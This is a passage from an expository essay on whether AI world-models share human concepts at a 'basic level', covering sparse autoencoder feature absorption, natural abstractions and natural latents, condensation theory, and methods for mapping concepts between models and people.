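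To see whether features had simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The parts were somewhat interpretable, since another AI model matched descriptions of them to the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But they accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original features. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which matters when people value an individual.

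Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn the right level for human values from a model's features, because the researcher would have to know that level before choosing the size.

### Features that go missing

When a "mathematics" feature splits into "algebra" and "geometry", we can still find the parts and recombine them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identifies a related problem that is harder to notice, which arises when one feature always comes with another, as "dog" always comes with "animal".

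In Chanin and colleagues' simplest demonstration, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If the dictionary represents them separately, it activates an average of 0.30 of these features per input. But it can also build the general information into the specific feature and leave the general feature inactive whenever the specific one is active, which lowers the average to 0.25 without changing the accuracy. Training favors the lower average, so the dictionary learns this second arrangement, which they call absorption.

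Chanin and colleagues found a real case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" responded instead. When they switched that feature off, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the part of the feature that carried information about the letter S. So the "short" feature had absorbed the information about spelling. They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

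This could cause serious errors in a translator. A feature that seems to mean "person" might respond to most people but not to nurses, because a feature for nurses had taken over its role in those cases. Someone who checked only the examples that activate the "person" feature most strongly would miss the gap. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples did better than any sparse autoencoder. But the classifier finds a concept at whatever level the labels specify, so we can't use it to learn which level the model mainly uses.

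### General features that come back

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) challenges the view that a larger dictionary simply gives finer features. It assumes that a model represents each text as a combination of a few "atomic" features from a fixed set. It proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole set will learn the most common of these features, and larger dictionaries will add rarer ones.

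Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save effort on most days. But to mention a tree on its own, the person would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for each. This creates some pressure to keep "tree" and "sidewalk" separate, and the same pressure works against combinations like "blue square".

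They tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. In three hierarchies, including one of biological species, the dictionaries recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned when it grew further.

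This overturns the idea that general features are permanently lost as dictionaries grow, and it weakens Leask and colleagues' case against a stable set of features. It doesn't affect their finding that small dictionaries miss information, which the new theory also predicts. However, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), from the same month, reports that the set of features isn't perfectly clean, with hidden mixtures of meanings and redundancy among features.

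If Peng and colleagues are right, a model has features at many levels at once, and a large enough dictionary will contain both the general and the specific ones. That helps anyone who needs a particular concept, but it gives no reason to expect a privileged middle level. The order in which dictionaries learn features doesn't obviously favour the middle either. "Animal" applies whenever "dog" does, so it is at least as common. If frequency alone decided the order, the most general features would come first, just as the most general categories score highest on cue validity.

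A feature can also exist but not activate as it should. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out what a good hierarchy of features should do. For example, whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, and usually at least as strongly. They tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder on visual data and found that the features were generally a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but absorption still damaged them. Sometimes the general feature got weaker as the specific one got stronger, without switching off completely. Chanin and colleagues' measure would have missed this.

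Some newer designs build the hierarchy in. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), a specific feature can contribute only when its parent is active, so it can't replace the parent. This may make the features more useful, but the designers choose how many levels there are, so we can't treat those levels as a discovery about the model.

A better test for a basic level inside a model would apply category utility to the model's features. Researchers could take "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", and calculate how much each category helps predict which features are active. They would need to repeat this with dictionaries of several sizes, because the best level depends on which features go into the formula. If "chair" had the highest category utility at every size and in several different models, that would be much stronger evidence than the names the models give to pictures.

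## When can a concept be translated from one world-model into another?

Studies of trained models can show whether those models divide the world as people do, but a future system might divide it differently. A translator would be more dependable if we could prove that certain concepts must be available to any system that predicts the world well. Several alignment researchers have looked for such a proof, and most start from Wentworth's idea of a natural abstraction.

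### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting what happens far away. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that many other kinds of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

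The argument for abstractability is that noise and chaos destroy most details. Suppose some balls bounce around a box without losing energy. Tiny errors in measuring their positions grow so quickly that nobody can predict where a particular ball will be later. But the number of balls, the size of the box and the total energy stay the same, so these are all that a distant observer can use. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

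If all three claims are true, an AI would have concepts for the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth regarded this as mainly an empirical question and proposed to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would list the abstractions in any environment. Researchers could apply it to the real world and check whether people recognised the concepts it listed.

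None of the three claims mentions a preferred level. A short summary might describe a dog, a pack of dogs or a dog's liver. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) mention basic-level categories as possibly relevant evidence from psychology. But they point out that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds, and suggest that psychology may be more useful for finding counterexamples. Even if AI systems converge on human-sized concepts, that may be because they learn from photographs, text and code that people made, rather than because the world favours that scale.

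### One set of abstractions or a menu

John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, people and AIs both converge on one definitive set of abstractions. In the "useful" version, there is a limited number of good abstractions, and people use some of them. An AI that learned enough of the good abstractions would probably learn the human ones too.

The evidence from different cultures is mainly a problem for the unique version. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that languages, cultures and even academic fields produce different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. Traditional Polynesian sailors, for example, thought about navigation in a way that modern sailors find hard to follow. The three meanings of *nibuhibu* within one Yi town are also a problem for that version.

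A menu of concepts can accommodate these differences, because people can choose different items from it. Berlin's ranks give this idea some support, since unrelated cultures seem to divide living things at the same few levels. Wentworth argues that someone who has never seen snow won't have the concept, but will immediately recognise snow as a distinct thing when they encounter it. If so, the environment determines which concepts are on the menu, and people pick them up through experience, so different people end up with different ones.

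If the useful version of the hypothesis is true, a translator would have candidate concepts to find, but someone would still have to choose the right one, which gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Jenner and colleagues cite Charlie Steiner's speculation that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for them to be much help with alignment. The hypothesis is also hard to test if its defenders can explain every failure to converge by saying that the world-models use different abstractions from the same set.

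### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell replaces the informal idea of a summary with a precise definition. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

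Their answer requires two conditions. Call the observed parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ and the latent Λ. The first condition, mediation, is that the parts are independent of each other once we know the latent:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The other condition is redundancy, which means that each part is enough to determine the latent without the other:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. Every sizeable region of the gas gives about the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the exact movements of the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

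For a simpler example, suppose a pair of socks is equally likely to be black or white, and each sock may or may not have a hole, independently of the other. Alice's latent is the colour of the pair. You can see the colour from either sock, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about the right sock by examining the left. Colour is therefore a natural latent.

Bob may have a different latent, such as the colour together with whether the left sock has a hole. This also makes the socks independent, and Alice's latent can be worked out from it. The same goes for any other latent that makes the socks independent. If Bob's latent left the colour uncertain, he could infer from a black left sock that the right one was black too, so the socks wouldn't be independent. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that makes the parts independent must determine whatever each part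 reveals on its own.

They also prove that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee, assuming her latent makes the parts independent. Bob could use the left sock itself as his latent, because once he knows everything about it, looking at it again can't tell him more about the right sock. He could also use the right sock. Alice must therefore be able to read her latent from either sock, which is the redundancy condition. If she had included the hole in the left sock, Bob couldn't have recovered her latent from the right sock alone.

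This guarantee works in the direction a translator needs. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the human concept has to be natural, but the AI's concepts can contain any amount of extra detail. Translation works in both directions if both latents are natural.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly, so the theorem has an approximate form. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. If the mediation error is ε<sub>med</sub> and the redundancy error is ε<sub>red</sub>, Bob's latent leaves at most this much uncertainty about Alice's:

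ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

Suppose the socks have faded, so that each one looks the right colour only 99% of the time. Seeing one sock then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the true colour, and the theorem guarantees translation to within 0.16 bits. If the socks look right only 90% of the time, that uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits and the bound to 0.94. There was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

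Combining observations can reduce the error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The two batches are independent given the bias, so knowing the bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

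This matters for everyday categories because single features are often unreliable. A dog may have three legs or never bark. But if we split a dog's features evenly into two bundles, either one will probably be enough to identify it as a dog.

### The toy taxonomy again

We can test the two conditions on the toy taxonomy of eight animals in four kinds and two groups. In the first version, each animal has eight attributes, of which one identifies its group, six identify its kind and one identifies the animal itself. Beak shape might be one of the six, with a different shape for each kind.

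If we pick an animal at random and look only at the six kind attributes, the label for its kind is a natural latent. Any one of the attributes reveals the kind, and once we know the kind, none of them can vary. But the label that qualifies depends on which attributes we compare:

| Attributes compared | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Two that identify the group | Group |
| One that identifies the group and one that identifies the kind | Group |
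| Two that identify the kind | Kind |
| One that identifies the kind and one that identifies the animal | Kind |
| Two that identify the animal | Individual animal |

The eight attributes together have no natural latent. A natural latent would have to be recoverable from the group attribute, which reveals only the group. The group label doesn't make the attributes independent, because the six kind attributes still vary together within a group. The kind label makes all eight attributes independent, but it can't be recovered from the group attribute. If each animal had two attributes of its own instead of one, the kind label would fail mediation too, because those two attributes would remain correlated.

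*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) discusses a weaker form of redundancy, which only requires that we can recover the latent after removing any one observation. The kind label passes this test for all eight attributes, but only because a single attribute distinguishes the two animals within a kind. If we add a second such attribute, the label for the individual animal qualifies instead. In this taxonomy, the weaker condition always selects the most specific label that at least two attributes reveal.

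Category utility is much less sensitive to such details. After we add the second individual attribute, the kind still scores 1.44 and the individual animal only 0.84. Category utility trades off how common a category is against how well it predicts features. The conditions for a natural latent include no such trade-off, because any correlation the latent leaves unexplained counts as an error, even if it involves trivial details of one animal. These conditions therefore give no reason to expect a preferred level in the middle.

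*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, another essay on the theory, applies it to taxonomies with an example in which the observed parts are individual dogs instead of attributes. The latent is the general information that applies to many dogs. This doesn't settle the level either, because two poodles resemble each other more than you would expect from general facts about dogs. To make them independent, the latent must also include facts about poodles. One commenter objected that the example is circular because it assumes from the start that dogs are a kind of thing.

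### Which variables, and at what cost?

Jenner and colleagues identify the choice of variables as one of the main problems. In their example, two particles are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right of it. If we describe the system by the two positions, each position reveals which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe such a system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two numbers share no information. The system therefore has a natural summary only under the first description.

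The toy taxonomy has this problem too. Suppose we replace the eight attributes with a longer list of features that are each present or absent. Learning that an animal lacks the beak of one kind rules out only that kind, so checking for that beak leaves an average of 1.19 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty about the animal's kind. The kind label therefore fails the strict redundancy condition even for the kind features. Under the weaker condition, the label that qualifies for the whole list changes from the kind to the individual animal, because one animal's own feature is present exactly when the other's is absent. Category utility is the same for both ways of recording the features.

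Wentworth replied to Jenner and colleagues that the physical world has a strongly preferred way of being divided up. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a unit, and it doesn't matter how we describe what is inside each region. In the toy taxonomy, this would mean keeping all the facts about an animal's beak together. Jenner was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable even though it mixes distant regions. Wentworth's argument is plausible for beaks and gears, but what the local regions would be for a concept like fairness is less clear.

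Jenner and colleagues also object that information theory doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute. Some mathematical functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and cryptography depends on them. If an AI stored the concept "child" encoded with such a function, all the information would be there, but no translator could recover it in practice. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem leaves the gap open because it shows only that a translation exists. People would also still have to work out which human words refer to natural latents, and which parts of the world those latents are defined over.

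Critics also pointed out that, as of 2023, several of the theory's results applied only at infinite distances, while most useful concepts matter at ordinary ones. For example, a gear's speed is important to someone standing next to it but irrelevant in another galaxy. Jenner and colleagues ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate at ordinary distances or blend smoothly into one another. The idea of a basic level assumes they are separate, but the theory had not settled the question. Wentworth agreed that the finite case was the right one to study, and later said it was harder than he had expected. The approximate theorem is progress on the finite case, since it applies to any finite set of observations.

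The theory also lacked a proof that natural abstractions are distinct from one another. A system could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or track some weighted sum of the two. Both quantities are redundant, so every such sum is redundant too, and the mathematics described all the redundant information at once without dividing it into concepts. No one had proved that learning systems would use natural abstractions, either. Wentworth and Lorell think this is likely for systems with limited capacity, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, but they offer this as an intuition.

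The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions may be the hardest to satisfy in practice. They must agree about the observations they use to compare their concepts, though they can disagree about other things. An AI that understands children's health much better than their parents do will make different predictions about it. The theorem as stated doesn't cover that case, even if the AI and the parents both have a good concept of a child.

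### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is meant to divide a model into separate concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is for clerks to fetch as little text as possible in total.

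Ordinary compression would put everything into one dense file, which the clerk would have to fetch for every question. If each question had its own notebook instead, the notebooks would repeat one another. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting the equations in a third notebook tagged for both is more efficient. The notebooks represent the theory's latent variables, and the best arrangement tends to have one for each piece of information that several answers share.

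If we record the toy taxonomy as eight attributes, it condenses perfectly into three notebooks of one bit each. The first contains the animal's group and is tagged for every attribute. The second contains which of the group's two kinds the animal belongs to and is tagged for the kind attributes and the individual attribute. The third contains which of the kind's two animals it is and is tagged only for the individual attribute. Answering a question about the group takes one bit, the kind two and the individual three, and no arrangement could do better. If a single notebook identified the animal, even a question about its group would take three bits. If every attribute had its own notebook, answering a question about two kind attributes would take four bits instead of two.

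Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same data must match, in the sense that the contents of a notebook and all the more general ones above it determine the contents of the corresponding set in the other condensation. In the toy taxonomy, this makes the group, the kind and the individual all translatable at once. Gillen and Chiang show that a condensation yields a strict natural latent for any set of observations that has no finer structure within it, which is why the kind label worked for the six kind attributes but not for all eight.

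Perfect condensation is possible only if a single observation determines every latent above it. Gillen and Chiang give a more realistic example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One point locates its cluster fairly accurately but not exactly, so the best arrangement they describe scores well but not perfectly. Demski adds that some data can't be condensed even approximately, and that the theory, like that of natural latents, doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The results also depend on the rather artificial rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag.

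Eisenstat's theory partly answers the question of whether levels are separate. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he imagines a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's overall position and shape and others for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, you can work out its overall shape without looking at a particular branch, and the two latents stay distinct. If they are closer in size, information about the branch mixes with information about the tree. Two good models may then have no one-to-one match between their concepts, but in some cases a few concepts in one model still determine each concept in the other. A translator might therefore have to read several of an AI's concepts together to recover "tree".

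*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) models how concepts split and merge as explanations improve. It uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper also treats ease of communication as part of what makes a concept good, and examines which concepts two agents with overlapping experience could both arrive at with very little communication. An account in which concepts change fits the history of words like "animal" better than a fixed list of natural abstractions does.

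Condensation also suggests how values could affect the level of people's concepts. Demski recommends thinking of the starting data as the questions someone wants to answer. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he describes a good condensation as one in which a few small pieces of information answer a typical question. Someone who never asks how one robin differs from another has no use for a notebook about individual robins, but a father asks many questions about his daughter, so a notebook about her is useful to him. Eisenstat's theorem applies only to people or systems that start with the same questions. If an AI has no reason to ask what a father asks, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will share his concepts.

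## How could a method for mapping concepts use the basic level?

Even if we proved that an AI must share our concept of a child, someone building a translator would still have to find that concept in the AI's model. The basic level could help in three ways. It could narrow the set of features people have to search, supply familiar concepts as fixed points for finding others, or guide the choice of labels when people train a model. Limiting the search is a proposal, illustrated below with invented figures. Researchers have tested ways of matching concepts and of training with labels, but only the work on labels compared different levels.

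### Why match concepts before values?

Rane and colleagues argue that an AI can't reliably infer what people value from what they do unless it also knows which concepts they are using, because these affect what people value and what they are capable of valuing. Suppose someone waiting to cross a road is standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the person understands bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. Similarly, someone who hasn't applied for financial support may not know that it exists.

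The paper includes a formula for how far wrong such an observer could go. It compares the plans that two observers would infer, one who allows for the person's mistaken picture of the situation and one who doesn't. The difference in total reward between these plans can be at most

γ × *R* × *D* / (1 − γ)²

Here *R* is the largest reward possible in a single step, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. *D* measures how much the person's beliefs about the results of an action differ from the truth, from 0 (no difference) to 2 (no overlap).

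If γ is 0.9, *R* is 1 and *D* is 0.1, the limit is 9. No plan can earn more than 10 in total, so a small misunderstanding could in principle lead to the loss of most of that. But the formula gives only an upper limit. For Alice, who thinks that an unlocked building is locked, *D* is 2 and the limit is 180. Any two plans can differ by at most 20, so the formula is uninformative in her case. The evidence for the argument comes mainly from the mazes.

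People also found the hard maze case difficult. About 70% of them identified the walker's preferred goal, compared with at least 98% in the other three cases. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but correlations based on four cases are weak evidence.

These results support the claim that we can't get a person's values right while ignoring their concepts. They don't quite show the stronger claim that concepts have to come first, because the successful method infers concepts and values together from the same behaviour.

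The researchers also specified for the method which feature of the maze a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that a real street has countless such features. Considering only basic-level concepts might shorten the list. If 20 distinctions could each be present or absent in someone's picture of the street, there are more than a million possible pictures. If 11 of those distinctions are at the basic level and we assume that people plan with only those, 2,048 pictures remain. But a bike lane is a kind of lane, which puts it below the basic level, so this shortcut might leave out the concept that explains why the person is standing there.

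### Searching fewer features

The same shortcut could apply to an AI's features. Researchers would start with a large dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder and arrange them in a hierarchy, with "animal" above "dog". They would then calculate each feature's category utility and keep the features that score higher than those above and below them. Finally, they would use labelled examples to find the human concept among the remaining features.

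Suppose the dictionary has 1,000,000 features and exactly one of them corresponds to "dog". Picking it out takes about 20 bits of information, because you have to halve the list about 20 times to reach one feature. If only 2,000 features are at the basic level, picking one of those takes about 11 bits. Restricting the search to that level therefore reduces the information needed by about 9 bits per concept.

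Saving nine bits makes little practical difference for a concept like "dog". A label that says whether a picture shows a dog provides at most one bit, so nine well-chosen pictures could provide the same information. Randomly chosen pictures are less informative. If 1% of them show dogs, each label provides at most 0.08 bits on average, so the full search needs at least 250 labels or so and the restricted one about 140. Labelling the extra 110 pictures takes little effort. The saving would matter more for a concept like "consent", where a reliable label might require a long investigation.

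Savings also add up when a concept corresponds to several features together. Picking three features from the full list takes about 57 bits, while picking them from the short list takes about 30. But all three have to be on the short list, and if each has an independent 90% chance of being there, the chance that all three are is 73%.

If the right feature isn't among the 2,000, the search won't find it, however much data it uses. The search will still produce a best match, which may look quite good. For example, someone looking for the AI's representation of one particular dog might find the feature for dogs in general, which responds correctly to every picture of that dog.

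A safer version would favour the 2,000 features without excluding the rest. Suppose we give them 90% of the initial probability and divide the other 10% among the remaining 998,000. Finding the right feature then takes about 11.1 bits if it is at the expected level and 23.3 if it isn't. Compared with treating all the features equally, this saves 8.8 bits when we are right about the level and adds 3.3 when we are wrong. It therefore saves bits on average if we are right more than about 27% of the time. When we are wrong, enough data can always correct the mistake.

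The strict version of the filter could remove concepts that human values depend on, such as "cruelty", which seems to be above the basic level, and "my daughter Ana", which is below every category. "Fairness" may have no levels above and below it to compare. The filter also wouldn't distinguish a feature for whether a child is safe from one for whether people would say it is, since both could be equally general.

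### Matching concepts by their neighbours

Another approach uses the relationships between concepts instead of labelled examples. *System alignment supports cross-domain learning and zero-shot generalisation* illustrates it with a person unpacking in a hotel abroad, with their back to a basketball game on television. The commentary is in a language they don't know, but they often hear cheering followed by the word "Michael". Later, with the sound off, they turn round and see that one player keeps scoring. They can reasonably guess that this player is Michael, although they never heard the name while looking at him.

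In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love tested whether entire sets of concepts contain enough information for guesses like this. They built one set from text, one from objects appearing together in photographs and one from sounds occurring together in recordings. For each set, they made a table of how similar every concept is to every other. A mapping pairs each concept in one set with a concept in another. To score a mapping, they arranged the two tables so that paired concepts were in the same positions, then calculated the correlation between the tables. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "truck" in both tables, pairing each word with the right object raises the score.

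They knew the correct pairs, so they could check whether mappings with better scores also had more correct pairs. For text and photographs, whether they did depended heavily on the number of concepts.

| Concepts | Possible mappings | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 0.16 |
| 30 | about 10³² | 0.67 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 0.96 |
| 300 | about 10⁶¹⁴ | 0.98 |

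A wrong mapping can easily score higher than the right one when there are few concepts. More concepts help because each one then has a more distinctive pattern of similarities to the rest. Adding the sounds as a third set also helped, mostly when there were few concepts.

The toy taxonomy of eight animals in four kinds and two groups shows why distinctiveness matters. There are 40,320 ways to match the animals with a second copy of themselves. Similarity alone can't narrow these to fewer than 128, because swapping the two animals in a kind, the two kinds in a group or the two groups preserves every similarity.

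If we already know which kind is which, we also know which group is which, but there are still 16 ways to match the individual animals. Basic-level concepts could therefore anchor the more general categories above them, but would help much less with what is below. Real concepts are less symmetrical than the toy ones, so they should be more informative as anchors. But if two children in a family have nearly the same relationships to everything else in a model, we can't tell which of them is Ana by matching the concept "child".

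Roads and Love's results show a similar weakness. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as "pear" and "apple", lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as "pear" and "violin", lowered it by 1.31%. The method is much better at finding the right group for a concept than at distinguishing concepts within a group. "Fair", "equal" and "deserved" probably belong to the same group, and many moral arguments are about the differences between them.

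The study also made the task easier than ontology identification in two ways. First, Roads and Love showed that the correct mapping tends to score well, but left finding it among the many possible mappings to future work. Second, people had already chosen the categories. The main set of visual concepts came from photographs that people and programs had labelled with words such as "dog", so every visual concept had a counterpart in the text. Alignment was still fairly good when the researchers used raw pixels instead, but they chose one picture for each human category. An AI's model may not contain one feature for each of our words.

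### Do children's first words make good anchors?

Children have to match words with things while they know very few of either, which is when the method works worst. Roads and Love suggested that the words children learn first might be unusually easy to align. Their score is 1 if no wrong mapping beats the correct one and 0 if every wrong mapping does. For the smallest sets they tested, early words averaged 0.65 and random words 0.53.

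*Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* (Aho, Roads and Love, 2023) studied this advantage with simulated learners. Each learner already knew some pairs of words and objects. It then saw two new words and two new objects, and paired them so that each word's similarities to the known words best matched its object's similarities to the known objects. For example, a learner who knows "car" and "apple" can work out which of two new objects is a truck and which is a pear.

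With only 21 known concepts, the learners chose correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better when their known concepts followed the order in which children learn words. The words children learn early were also easier to infer than others.

Neither study compared levels, so neither tested whether early words helped because they are basic-level. That explanation would support the mapping claim, and children do tend to say basic-level nouns first. But the 418 concepts that Aho and colleagues used all had one-word names, which would exclude "kitchen chair" and many other subordinate categories, so the words that children learn later were probably mostly basic-level too. If so, the advantage of early words must come from something else.

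Aho and colleagues' analysis points to density, meaning how many close neighbours a concept has. Early concepts tend to have many, and similarities between close neighbours vary less when researchers repeat the calculation from a different starting point. Rosch's account of what makes a category basic emphasises how different basic-level categories are from one another, rather than density. The two ideas don't directly conflict, because the visual similarities here came from which objects appear together in photographs, so a fork and a plate can be neighbours without having much in common.

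The researchers then built learners that chose concepts for their structure instead of following children's vocabulary. The best of these were optimised for the matching task. They did better than the learners that followed children, and 57% of their concepts were early ones. Other learners used no early concepts and still reached up to 90% accuracy. Someone choosing anchors for a translator would do better to measure how well candidate concepts align than to assume children's words or basic-level words are best.

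None of these experiments shows that the method can find "fairness". People can draw a box around a dog or a ball in a photograph, but not around fairness. In text, however, "fairness" has neighbours such as "judge", "share" and "cheat", some of which are more concrete. We could try to match the concrete words first and use them to locate the abstract one.

A theory of how children learn words gives some reason to think this could work. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues describe the psychologist Susan Carey's view that children first learn many words as placeholders and gradually learn what they mean. Two people who share a word can use it to discuss what they mean and understand each other better, even before their concepts match. Similarly, an approximate match for "fairness" could be a starting point for asking the AI questions.

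### Translating without any anchors

Mapping concepts between models trained on similar material may not require anchors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for translating between models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Two such models can give the same passage completely different numbers. The method used a million embeddings from each model, with no passage in common, so it had no pairs of embeddings of the same text to learn from.

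The vec2vec method converts embeddings from both models into a shared space and back. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator improves until this becomes difficult. Training also penalises the translator if an embedding changes when it is translated to the other model's space and back, or if similar passages are no longer similar after translation.

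Jha and colleagues tested the method by translating the embeddings of new passages and checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidate embeddings was the correct one. For models built on different underlying networks, it was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. This is much stronger evidence than Roads and Love's that a usable mapping can be found without labels, because Jha and colleagues found one.

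The translators had learned from Wikipedia answers and the questions people asked. On medical records, their success rate for models built on different networks fell to between 1% and 60%. Between ordinary text models and CLIP, which also learned from images, the rate ranged from almost 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, it reached 81% accuracy with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, but only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

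The method doesn't use a preferred level. If two models have learned from large amounts of ordinary human text, their overall structure may be enough to match them, in which case basic-level anchors would add little. Anchors could be more useful where the method did badly, such as between text and images or in specialised subjects. This is worth testing because a future AI may learn many of its concepts from something other than ordinary text.

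Translation between embeddings also works for passages about things that aren't objects, including fairness. Jha and colleagues compared the translated embeddings with the names of possible topics. For tweets, this identified topics about as well as using a single model for both the tweets and the topic names. It worked much less well for medical records. With models built on different networks, the ten best guesses included a correct disease for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when a single model was used for both the records and the disease names.

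We could compare a translated story with the word "fairness" in the same way. But this would probably tell us whether the story is *about* fairness, not whether what happens in it is fair. For example, a report of a judge taking bribes is about fairness because the judge was unfair. A translator for a value concept has to tell these two properties apart.

### Which labels make a model more human?

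Researchers can train a model to have more human-like concepts, instead of searching for human concepts in a finished model. They usually train an image classifier by giving each picture one label, often a specific one such as "Dalmatian". *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared this with using basic-level labels such as "dog".

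They trained the same type of network on the same pictures, with either 1,000 subordinate labels or the 308 basic-level labels that cover them. Then they measured how well the similarities between pictures in each network predicted people's ratings for 7,140 pairs. The network with subordinate labels explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the one with basic-level labels explained 57%. When they trained a network on one set of labels and then added the other, the result depended mainly on which set they added last. The network explained 57% of the variation if they added the basic-level labels last, and 41% if they added the subordinate labels last.

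Basic-level labels also gave the network a clearer hierarchy. The network separated natural things from artificial ones, although the labels didn't include that distinction. With subordinate labels, it scattered dog breeds across several clusters.

The networks trained with basic-level labels also generalised new words more like people do. Someone who hears the invented word "dax" used for one Dalmatian will often apply it to other dogs, but after hearing it used for three Dalmatians, they are more likely to restrict it to Dalmatians. The networks showed the same pattern, though the researchers had built some of the narrowing into the formula they used to predict generalisation.

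This is the most direct evidence for training at the basic level, but it is limited. Peterson and colleagues note that in earlier work, a different network trained only on subordinate labels predicted the ratings about equally well. So basic-level labels are not essential, and they may just have compensated for a weakness in this network. The study also didn't test superordinate labels such as "animal".

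*Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) compared several ways of training a network. Training on superordinate labels and then basic-level ones best predicted both people's similarity judgements and activity in the visual cortex. This is consistent with Peterson and colleagues, because the best scheme also ended with basic-level labels. But it suggests that a network benefits from learning broad distinctions first, so basic-level labels alone may not be the best choice.

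Findings on Ecoset, an image dataset with basic-level labels, seem to conflict more sharply. *An ecologically motivated image dataset* reports that networks trained on Ecoset are better models of human behaviour and of the higher-level visual cortex. But *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that such networks had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgements. These findings can both be true, because the studies used different tests and a network can be better than its competitors without being very good.

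### Learning from human similarity judgements

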